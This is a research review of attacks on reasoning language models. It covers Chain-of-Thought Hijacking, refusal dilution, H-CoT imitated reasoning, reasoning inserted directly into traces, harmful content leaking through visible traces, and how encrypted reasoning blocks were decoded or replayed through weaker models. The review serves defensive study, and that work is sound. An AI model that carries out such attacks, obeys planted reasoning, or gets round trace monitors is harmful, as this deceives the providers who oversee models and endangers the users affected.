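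More reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether the request broke the rules. In another test, an attacking model could rewrite harmful requests freely, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually began by removing signs of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues think the grader was stricter than OpenAI's policies, so many of these "successes" were answers the policies allowed. For instance, when asked how people had plagiarized academic work in the past, the model gave a general account that the grader marked as harmful, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. If a policy permits an answer, longer reasoning won't produce a refusal. This limits what deliberative alignment can do about dual-use requests, such as those for exploits.

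The team also found a "think less" attack, a prompt that made models reason less. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider could watch for unusually short traces, but unusually long ones can be a bad sign too. Raising the reasoning level helped on average, but at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model's computation was in the top 5% for that level than when it was at the median. The team attributes this to unproductive loops, which it calls "nerd sniping".

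### The same models with and without reasoning

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) found that open-weight reasoning models were, on average, only slightly harder to jailbreak than the non-reasoning models they were paired with. Across 35 attacks on three pairs of models, the average success rate was 42.5% against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others. The reasoning models produced malware less often (65.5% against 84.4%), but an automated search that refines its prompts succeeded about twice as often against them (63.0% against 30.8%).

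Even that large difference is hard to interpret. Reasoning was associated with a rise from 3.7% to 81.5% in the DeepSeek pair but a fall from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair, and the study included only one attack of this type. The models within each pair also differ in more than reasoning. The two Llama models, for example, have 70 billion and 49 billion parameters and come from different companies. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a clearer disadvantage for reasoning in a small model called Pangu. Before any attack, the ordinary version scored 99.8% for safety and the reasoning version scored 75.0%.

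Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, made a cleaner comparison by turning reasoning on and off in the same four open-weight models. They used fixed sets of harmful and harmless prompts, with no attacker adapting to the replies. For 70% to 97% of prompts, reasoning did not change whether the model refused or complied in the majority of its replies. Where it did, no model improved on both sets. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning mostly shifted the balance between caution and helpfulness in these models, whereas OpenAI had reported that o1 improved on both.

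### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

An attacker can also exploit the reasoning itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed long, harmless puzzle reasoning before a harmful request, so that the model spent most of its effort on the puzzle. A program used another language model to draft the text for each request and revise it based on whether the target model refused and how long the target's reasoning trace was. The program didn't need to read the trace.

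On 100 requests from HarmBench, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models succeeded between 5% and 69% of the time on the same four models, and no more than 22% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet. Automated judges graded the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain such a large improvement.

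These rates show that the attack works, but not that longer reasoning is the cause. Two smaller experiments varied the amount of reasoning directly. On s1-32B, an open-weight research model, harmful requests succeeded 27% of the time when the researchers cut the reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. On GPT-5-mini, the hijacking attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With only 50 requests per setting, these differences are too small to show that effort mattered.

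Zhao and colleagues propose that a long reasoning trace weakens the model's internal refusal signal, an effect they call refusal dilution. To test this in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, they first found its refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Removing that direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. They then measured how far the model's internal state at the last input token extended in that direction, using traces of about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, this signal shrank in the later layers as the trace grew. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

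The proposed cause involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A 50-token request makes up 5% of a 1,000-token text but only about 0.1% of a 47,000-token one, so it may have little influence by the time the model answers. The researchers also compared attention to the harmful request with attention to the puzzle in the prompt. Extra reasoning should reduce both, but attention to the request fell more. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length, since working on the puzzle would tend to keep attention on it.

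The team then switched off six of the attention components that had shifted most as the trace grew. This weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six chosen at random, which is good evidence that these components contribute to refusal in Qwen3-14B. Nobody outside the companies can check for the same mechanism in Gemini or Claude, because the measurements require access to the models' weights.

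### When the model settles on a refusal

Refusal dilution matters most if the decision to refuse or comply is still open while the model reasons. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found evidence that the decision is still open at that stage, at least in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They averaged the model's internal activity over the first 150 tokens of its reasoning traces, separately for harmful requests it had refused and harmful requests it had answered. The difference between the two averages gave them a "caution" direction. Activity along this direction was high where the trace contained phrases about legal or ethical concerns.

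Removing the caution direction everywhere raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.00 to 0.78. Removing it only while the model wrote its reasoning, and leaving activity during the final answer unchanged, raised the score to 0.69. Removing a direction calculated from the end of the prompt, where refusal seems to be determined in ordinary chat models, gave a score of only 0.06. Altering the reasoning alone can therefore turn a refusal into compliance, although an attacker needs the model's weights to make these edits.

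Ri and colleagues found that the decision comes earlier in their four models. A simple classifier could usually predict refusal or compliance from the model's internal activity at the first token of the trace, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. The researchers also cut traces short, generated several answers from each, and measured how unsettled the outcome still was with 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers that refuse. This score is 1 when answers split evenly between refusal and compliance, and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about what one would get if 95% of answers agreed. The text could still switch between helping and refusing, but about 74% of these switches came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

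The two studies disagree about whether the prompt already determines the outcome, perhaps because they used different models and Yamaguchi's team had only 81 examples in its main dataset. But both are consistent with a decision early in the reasoning, since 150 tokens is a small part of most traces. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), which tests a defense, also supports this. In models that also process images, steering only the first steps of the reasoning was enough to redirect many unsafe answers.

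A model that decides early whether to comply could still be hijacked. The trace in a hijacking attack starts with a puzzle, so the model may decide to comply before it pays much attention to the harmful request. The four models' ordinary traces can't show whether this happens.

### Control over the length and content of the reasoning

The evidence for and against reasoning comes partly from different kinds of experiments. Zaremba's team had the model reason more, and it could use the extra tokens to examine the request. In hijacking, the attacker lengthens the trace by giving the model other work, so a longer trace doesn't necessarily contain more reasoning about safety. *RAPO* (2026) found that safety took up a larger share of the trace when models refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share fell as attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning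 about safety causes refusals, because a model that is already going to comply is likely to write less about safety anyway.

The strength of the attack matters too. Extra reasoning effort made known jailbreaks less successful against o1, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5-mini under an attack that a program tuned for each request. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps most when an attack resembles the training data. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open-weight models can also benefit, provided the attacker can't see the reasoning trace.

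The s1-32B result is harder to reconcile with the others, because that experiment involved no puzzle. The researchers only encouraged longer reasoning, and the model became less safe. It already complied with half the requests when its reasoning ran to its natural length, so longer reasoning may mainly have made it better at carrying them out. A developer can't assume that reasoning will add caution to a model that had little to begin with.

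### Tests on newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They split 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole request, and ended each prompt with a neutral question, so the model had to work out the goal before it could refuse. The table shows the share of safe responses on the version of the test that required the most inference.

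| Model | Request stated outright, 64,000-token text | Request inferred, no surrounding text | Request inferred, 64,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 28% | 11% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 52% | 40% |

The models could reassemble harmless requests that were split the same way, so they probably understood most of the harmful ones. More reasoning effort improved refusals, particularly in long texts, but didn't eliminate unsafe answers. Surrounding text made most models less safe, as refusal dilution would predict, though Qwen3-Next became safer, rising from 29% to 64%.

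These models and the four main targets of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking all date from 2025. Zhao's team shared its prompts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publication, and several of these companies began evaluating countermeasures, so the original success rates may no longer hold.

Stronger reasoning can also make a successful jailbreak more useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks worsened the answers of Anthropic's models. Performance fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mainly need recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

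## What visible reasoning gives an attacker

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking worked even though the attacker never read the target's reasoning. An attacker who can read it may gain more. The reasoning may contain the harmful information itself, even when the final answer is a refusal. It may also show why the model refused, which would help the attacker reword the request. It also shows what the model's reasoning looks like, so the attacker can send back an imitation or an altered version.

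### Harmful content in the trace

A model can work out a harmful answer in its reasoning and then refuse to give it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model's reasoning trace described ways to conceal the mace, but its final answer was a refusal. An attacker who can see the trace gets the methods despite the refusal.

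Panfilov and colleagues explain that developers train models to keep harmful information out of answers, but not necessarily out of reasoning. In one of the researchers' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned extensively about how to steal particular cars and then gave a harmless answer. Developers have a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning trace, because doing so could make the trace less useful to the monitors that read it.

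The *TRACE* dataset contains 5,000 reasoning traces and their answers from four small open-weight models responding to harmful and harmless prompts. By majority vote, three larger models labeled 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers unsafe. These percentages overstate the problem for ordinary models, because two of the four models had been modified to remove their refusals. They also don't show how often an unsafe trace came with a safe answer.

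A provider that displays traces can screen them with a classifier, but *TRACE* tested 18 existing classifiers and found that most did best on prompts and worst on traces. It measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best classifier for traces scored 84% on traces, 86% on answers and 88% on prompts. WildGuard scored 86% on prompts but 60% on traces.

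Screening also has to happen before the text reaches the user. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often displayed a harmful answer before replacing it with an apology. A user could copy the answer and the trace in the meantime.

### Longer traces

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and colleagues measured how the risk from a visible trace changes with its length. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, the software ended the reasoning and prompted the model for its final answer. If the model stopped reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

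The team sent the models 450 harmful requests without any jailbreak and scored the final answers and the reasoning traces separately. Longer reasoning made little difference to the robustness of the final answers, and Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of requests at every reasoning budget. When the team scored only the traces, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew.

The team ran the same comparison for prompt injection and prompt extraction, in which the attacker tried to obtain a secret from the system prompt. The table shows how robustness changed between the smallest and largest budgets. The examples in the two columns sometimes come from different models.

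| Attack | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Roughly flat | Fell by 20% to 40% |
| Prompt injection | Rose from about 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | Fell from about 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Prompt extraction | Rose from about 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Fell by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |

For injection and extraction, the prompts explicitly told the models which instructions to ignore or what to keep secret, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply those rules. The harmful requests came without such a rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are also more ambiguous, much as Zaremba's team had found with o1.

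The trace scores for harmful requests don't measure how useful the harmful text was, because the judge classified responses only as compliance or refusal. A trace that names a method in passing is less dangerous than one that sets out every step.

However, the team used plain requests and expects attacks designed for the trace to do more damage. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such attack, which selects triggers to bring harmful content into the reasoning steps.

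### A bound on the risk of exposure

Wu and colleagues explain the trend with a simple bound. Suppose that at every position in the trace, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful. The chance of getting through one token safely is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *L* tokens safely is at most (1 − *p*)^*L*. The chance that at least one harmful token appears is therefore at least

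1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is 0.0001, this comes to about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and about 80% for one of 16,000. The formula has the same form as the one for repeated jailbreak attempts, but here the tokens don't have to be independent, because *p* is a minimum that holds after any earlier text.

Extending a reasoning trace can't remove harmful text that has already appeared, so a longer trace is at least as likely to contain some. But the risk approaches 100% as the trace grows only if the chance of a harmful token never falls below some fixed minimum, which is doubtful. Ri and colleagues found that models often stay strongly biased toward their initial decision, even when parts of the trace look like deliberation. A model that has decided to refuse might write thousands of tokens about its policies with almost no chance of adding instructions for a weapon. The total risk would then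 level off well below 100%.

The risk may also change near the end of the trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the internal refusal signal drops sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning. In better-aligned models, it drops little or rises. The signal measures refusal, not harmful text, but this finding makes it less plausible that the risk per token is constant.

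The team's results don't fit a constant risk per token well. Judged by its trace, R1-Qwen-14B failed the injection test about 10% of the time at 100 tokens and more than 80% of the time at 16,000. A constant *p* of 0.0001 gives about 80% at 16,000 tokens but 1% at 100. To get 10% at 100 tokens, *p* would have to be about 0.001, which would make failure almost certain by 5,000 tokens. The risk per token was probably higher early in the trace, or much higher for some prompts than for others.

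A single harmful token also matters more in some attacks than in others. A password may be only a few tokens long, so even a brief leak can reveal it, but usable instructions for making a weapon require a long, coherent passage. For harmful requests, the bound therefore applies to the chance that something objectionable appears, which is higher than the chance that the attacker learns something useful.

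Finally, the bound compares shorter and longer versions of the same trace, which suits the experiment because the software only cut off or extended the reasoning. But many commercial models have an effort setting, and a model at high effort may reason differently from the start. Its longer trace could in principle contain less harmful text than a shorter trace produced at low effort.

### Why exposure matters more for some attacks

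Wu and colleagues caution that a less robust trace isn't always a practical danger. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so it matters little if the model considers the planted instruction in its trace and then ignores it. In prompt extraction, a secret is exposed as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can read. With harmful requests, the attacker can copy dangerous instructions from the trace even if the answer is safe. The steep decline in robustness to prompt injection is therefore the least worrying of the three.

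Prompt injection becomes more serious when a model can use tools while it reasons, because it can send an email or unlock a door before the trace ends, even if nobody can read the trace. To test this risk, the team told open-weight models that they could call tools while reasoning, then gave them 750 examples with planted instructions meant to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted all of these at a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% at 8,000.

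The models had no built-in ability to call tools as they reasoned, so the experiment is only a proof of concept. It still shows a risk that hiding the trace can't remove. A provider would have to check the tool calls.

### Clues about why a model refuses

A trace can also help an attacker find a better wording for a request. Kuo and colleagues divide reasoning into a justification phase, in which the model considers whether a request is allowed, and an execution phase, in which it works out how to fulfill it. They argue that displaying the justification phase reveals how the model interprets its safety policy. If a model wrote that a chemistry question seemed to have no professional purpose, for example, an attacker would know to invent one, whereas they could only guess at the reason for a bare refusal.

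The direct evidence for this advantage is weak. Kuo's team tried to exploit the justification phase of OpenAI's o1 by rewriting its objections as statements that the request complied with policy. They sent the altered text back with the request, and o1 still refused. Adding imitated execution steps didn't help while the false justification remained. The team thinks an explicit claim about policy prompts the model to check it.

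Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeeded almost every time without clues from the reasoning traces, so reading them could hardly have raised its success rates, though it might have reduced the number of attempts.

Some providers have limited these clues. In early 2025, Kuo's team noticed that the web version of o3-mini showed only the word "None" in place of its reasoning for some dangerous requests. They welcomed the change and recommended that providers hide any reasoning about safety.

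### Imitated reasoning

Kuo's team had much more success when it imitated only the execution phase. For OpenAI's models, the researchers asked o1 a harmless question related to each harmful one and collected the working steps that ChatGPT displayed. They then wrote similar steps for the harmful request and included them in an ordinary user message, to get the model to start solving the problem without first considering whether it should. They call the attack H-CoT, short for "hijacking chain-of-thought".

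The team tested it on 50 requests about serious crimes, all presented as teaching material. The table shows how often the models refused or gave a harmless, evasive answer before and after the team added imitated reasoning.

| Model | Request alone | With imitated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.2% | 5.4% |
| o1-pro | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini | 91.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8.4% | 0.0% |

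The results for OpenAI's models are the most informative, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini already answered most of the requests. An older attack that presents the conversation as a cipher got harmful answers from o1 32% of the time and from o3-mini 75%. But on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, it averaged 0.5 for o1 and 1.4 for o3-mini, compared with 4.3 and 4.5 for H-CoT. A language model assigned these scores, and nobody checked whether the criminal advice would have worked.

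The attacker didn't need to see the target model's own reasoning. The researchers attacked o3-mini through an API that returned no reasoning, using steps modeled on o1's. They write that the attack worked somewhat less well on o3-mini and suggest the borrowed steps as a reason, but their averages are slightly higher for o3-mini than for o1. Hiding one model's reasoning may therefore do little to protect it if a similar model's reasoning is visible.

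With DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, the team mostly reused the models' own traces from attempts that had already succeeded. The team left in the parts about safety, and these models didn't refuse as o1 had. Gemini's new answers also tended to resemble the answer that the trace came from. For example, five answers to the same question offered between two and four criminal strategies. When the team sent back the trace from an answer with four, the new answers had at least four. A visible trace can therefore help an attacker who succeeds occasionally to succeed reliably.

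The commercial models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, but attacks that imitate a model's reasoning have continued to work on newer models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put fabricated reasoning into user messages and into text returned by tools. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with baseline rates near zero.

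Ye and colleagues also offer an explanation. A language model receives the conversation as one stream of text, with labels for the parts that come from the user, the tools and the model itself. The researchers measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affects this representation more than its label does. Models therefore represent text that sounds like their reasoning in much the same way as their actual reasoning. The strength of this confusion, measured before the model had written any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

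This is how an attacker can influence a model's reasoning from an ordinary message box. Attackers can also use the technique for more than obtaining harmful instructions. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes 25 kinds of injected thoughts for testing whether a model will leak personal data from a database it is supposed to protect. All of them are sent only through the user's query.

It is less clear how much such attacks depend on a visible trace. A displayed trace gives the attacker an example to copy, but the H-CoT experiments didn't test steps written by someone who had never seen o1's reasoning. By 2026 there were so many public traces from open-weight models that an attacker could probably learn the general style without seeing the target model's traces.

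Kuo's team proposes a defense that doesn't depend on secrecy. The provider would separate the request from any text that resembles reasoning, and judge the request alone. If the request is dangerous, the system would discard the added reasoning. Separating the two might be difficult when the added steps also contain part of the request, and the team didn't test the idea.

### Text written directly into the reasoning

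An attacker with write access to the reasoning trace can insert a passage there directly, instead of having to persuade the model that text in a user message is its own reasoning. This requires a downloaded model or an API that accepts prefilled reasoning, because seeing the trace doesn't let the attacker change it.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether open-weight models would notice unhelpful text inserted at the start of their reasoning on math, science and coding problems. Most of the models could identify thoughts about the wrong problem when asked directly, but they usually continued those thoughts when they appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original level.

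Larger models recovered less well from short, irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning. With this interference, the smallest DeepSeek model tested scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although the larger models did better on the same problems without it. In 28 of the 30 failures the researchers read from the largest model, it had continued in the style of the inserted thought. It often stopped to check its work, but it was checking its solution to the wrong problem. Ending the inserted text with a suggestion to think again helped, but accuracy stayed well below normal.

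The team then tried this as a jailbreak. They asked each model a harmless question and inserted one of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into its reasoning, along with a short jailbreak prompt written to look like the model's own thought. In all three model families, the smallest model resisted best, usually by returning to the harmless question. When the team instead put the harmful request and nearly the same jailbreak prompt in the user message, larger DeepSeek models resisted better than smaller ones. A model that resists ordinary jailbreaks therefore may not resist those inserted into its reasoning.

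Larger models may simply be better at continuing any passage coherently. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it.

In *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) used longer and more deliberate insertions. They trained a small model to reason about harmful requests without refusing or giving warnings, and placed its output at the start of a larger model's reasoning. They counted a request as a success if at least one of five attempts produced an answer that two automated judges both classed as harmful.

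| Target | Request alone | With inserted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 22% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% |

The researchers didn't query the larger models while preparing the text, so a provider would have had no queries to notice before the first real attempt. But all four targets were open-weight models that the team ran on its own machines, and an attacker with that much access could also remove the models' refusals altogether. The method would matter more against a hosted model whose API accepts prefilled reasoning, because the attacker can't edit that model's weights.

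Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues also ran H-CoT on the same four models, and it succeeded 90% to 98% of the time. This shows that text in an ordinary user message can work about as well as text in the reasoning itself. It doesn't show which attack is stronger, because each used its own set of requests and H-CoT queried the target beforehand.

The researchers conclude that exposed reasoning is a vulnerability, and they exclude models that hide their reasoning because an attacker couldn't insert text into it. But the attacker in their experiment never read the target's reasoning, so the results support only the narrower conclusion that letting an attacker write to the reasoning is dangerous. The researchers recommend isolating the reasoning from user input, which addresses this danger and would work whether or not the reasoning is visible.

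Developers can also train models to recover from bad reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) tests models by starting their reasoning with fluent but flawed or unsafe text, and proposes training on such examples. Qi's team had earlier taken the same approach with answers.

### Comparing the same model with its trace shown and hidden

Most of these experiments don't isolate the effect of visibility. Wu's team scored the trace and the answer separately, but didn't test an attacker who read the traces and adapted to them. Kuo's team compared its attack with no attack, but didn't repeat the attack with all traces hidden. In the studies where attackers wrote into the reasoning, they had a different kind of access from reading it. To measure how much a visible trace helps, researchers would have to run the same attacker against the same model with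 the same number of attempts, once with the trace shown and once with it hidden.

A test of how much visible reasoning helps attackers could compare attacks in which they see the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. The target should be a well-defended model, where attacks succeed rarely enough for the trace to make a visible difference. Counting the attempts and money needed to find a first universal jailbreak would show whether clues in the trace make the search faster or less expensive, which can't be seen from a final success rate. The test would also have to count an attack as successful if harmful instructions appear in the displayed trace, even if the answer omits them, since the attacker can copy them.

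## How well hiding the reasoning works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped returning raw reasoning traces through their APIs. An attacker who can't see a trace can't copy harmful material from it, and Wu and colleagues found more such material in longer traces. Hiding the trace doesn't stop every attack on reasoning models, since Zhao and colleagues carried out Chain-of-Thought Hijacking without reading any traces. It also doesn't help if attackers can recover the trace, as researchers did in 2026 with models from all three companies.

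### How and why providers hide traces

Anthropic's API documentation page *Thinking* describes two ways of hiding a trace. The API can return a summary written by a separate model, or it can leave the reasoning field empty, which is the default for newer Claude models. No setting returns the raw trace, and customers pay for all the hidden tokens either way. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. In 2025, Anthropic told customers who needed full traces from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

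With either setting, the API also returns an encrypted reasoning block. A model that pauses to use a tool, such as a weather service, needs its earlier reasoning when the result arrives. The provider could keep that reasoning on its servers, but many customers use APIs "statelessly", meaning their own software stores the conversation and sends it back with each request. OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning for stateless use, including for organizations that don't let it retain their data.

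When OpenAI released o1-preview, it said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it hides traces for reasons of user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor them, for instance for signs that the model is manipulating the user. The programmer Armin Ronacher observes that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see.

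Providers would have a competitive reason to hide traces even if none contained anything dangerous. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's output, and traces make much better training data than final answers because they show each step of the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors of large-scale distillation.

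### The flaw in encrypted reasoning blocks

Providers don't publish details of how they encrypt reasoning blocks, but the cryptographer Matthew Green tested the blocks in May 2026 and reported the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He concluded that they use authenticated encryption, which scrambles the text and lets the server detect any change to it. The blocks grew when the model reasoned more, and changing the scrambled part produced an error.

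However, the servers accepted unaltered blocks that Green sent back out of order, in new conversations and even under a different account, so he inferred that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number under one account, and the number appeared in the reply when he replayed the block under another. But if he had told the model to keep something secret, it mostly did so in the new conversation too.

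Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI called them unreproducible, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

He also found a leak that better encryption can't fix. He gave a model a secret and had it do a long calculation if one bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible reply was the same either way, but the length of the encrypted block and the response time both revealed the bit. This method recovers one bit at a time, so it works much better for a short password than for instructions for a weapon.

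### A weaker model as decoder

Panfilov and colleagues turned Green's observation into a practical attack in July 2026. They took an encrypted block from a strong model, placed it in a conversation with a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to copy out the reasoning as if it were its own. The company's servers decrypted the block for the weaker model, so the researchers didn't have to break the encryption. They also didn't have to jailbreak the stronger model, which was better trained not to reveal its reasoning.

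The attack was possible because the encryption authenticated the content of a block but not the context it came from. Providers had a practical reason for this design, since letting models read one another's blocks allows a customer to switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning.

| Provider | Which models could read which blocks in July 2026 | Model used as decoder |
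|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any tested model could read any other's, except those of Claude Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could read one another's and those of earlier models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Any tested model could read any other's | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

Haiku 4.5 was the weakest decoder but the easiest to use, needing only one fixed prompt in the main test. The more capable GPT-5.6 Luna needed different prompts for different blocks, repeated attempts and ways around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. The team estimates that decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku would cost about $720.

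No other Claude model could read Fable 5's reasoning blocks, so an attacker would have had to get Fable 5 itself to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic could therefore already isolate one model's reasoning from weaker Claude models, but it left the other models' reasoning exposed.

Nobody outside the companies can compare a decoded trace with the original, so Panfilov and colleagues used the number of reasoning tokens that providers report for billing. They decoded traces from 120 programming problems, fed each decoded trace back to the model that had produced the original, and compared its length in tokens with the reported number. The two were close for most problems, so the decoder probably hadn't summarized the trace or left out large parts. But a paraphrase of the same length would also pass this check.

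Another experiment by the team gives better evidence that the decoded text was real. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 sessions posted online. In genuine users' sessions, they found 704 private items, such as names, passwords and the secret keys that give software access to a service. All but 64 also appeared in the visible part of the conversation. The decoder worked from the encrypted blocks and could hardly have guessed hundreds of matching details.

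### Harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer

The team tested this as a jailbreak only once, in the example about stealing cars. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reason in depth about why certain cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the trace decoded by Haiku 4.5 included vulnerable makes and the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

This proof of concept shows that an attacker could recover harmful information that the model had left out of its answer. It doesn't show how often the method would work, or whether it would work for something as dangerous as a nerve agent. Anthropic could have stopped such an attack at two other points. A classifier can check the stronger model's reasoning as the model generates it, and an output classifier can check the decoded text when it appears in the weaker model's reply.

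Gray Swan reported a similar gap between reasoning and answer after a 2025 contest in which competitors could see reasoning traces. It said that detailed instructions could steer a model's reasoning separately from its answer, so that either one could be harmful while the other looked benign. A provider that checks only one of them will miss some attacks.

Portable blocks also let attackers insert reasoning into a model's context. They couldn't edit a block, but they could get one model to produce the reasoning they wanted and pass the block to another. The researchers had o4-mini reason about backing up presentation files to an outside server, then moved the block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide, the script also uploaded the presentation to that server.

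This was a prompt injection against anyone who continued a shared session and could not read the planted reasoning. An attacker could also use it to jailbreak a model, by inserting reasoning in which another model had agreed to a harmful request. Encryption had therefore failed to stop attackers from reading the hidden reasoning or writing their own.

### Repairs to the encrypted blocks

Panfilov and colleagues informed the providers before publishing in August 2026, and the same attacks then stopped working. The researchers propose two main ways to fix the underlying flaw.

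The simplest fix is to store the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random identifier, so an attacker would have no block of reasoning to move. But the provider would need more storage and a more complicated API, and some customers don't want the provider to retain their data at all.

The other option is to bind each block to its context. If the provider includes the customer's identity in the data that the encryption authenticates, the server can reject a block sent from another account. This stops strangers from decoding blocks that someone has posted online, but not an attacker who moves blocks between their own conversations. The team therefore suggests a chain of fingerprints, which in slightly simplified notation is

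*f*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = H( user ‖ session ‖ H(*r*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ *s*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ *s*<sub>1</sub> )

Here *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is the reasoning in block *n*, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are extra values called salts, and ‖ means joining pieces of data. H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The provider attaches the fingerprint *f*<sub>*n*+1</sub> to the next block. If someone moves that block to another account or session, or puts it after a different block, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server can reject the block.

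The chain would make extraction harder but not impossible, because an attacker could still replay an entire conversation in its original order. Binding also interferes with ordinary uses, such as shortening a long conversation or continuing it in two different directions. It does not protect blocks that people have already published, so the provider also has to retire the old keys, which prevents customers from resuming old sessions.

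Anthropic has since introduced similar restrictions. On its newer models, *Preserved thinking* ties a thinking block to the system prompt, the available tools and every earlier message, and the API can reject a request if the customer has changed any of these. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or a linked account.

Most weaker Claude models can no longer read the blocks of current stronger ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, can't read Claude Opus 5.5's blocks, though Opus 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's. Haiku 5.5 can still read blocks from the older Opus 4.8, so older models have less of this protection.

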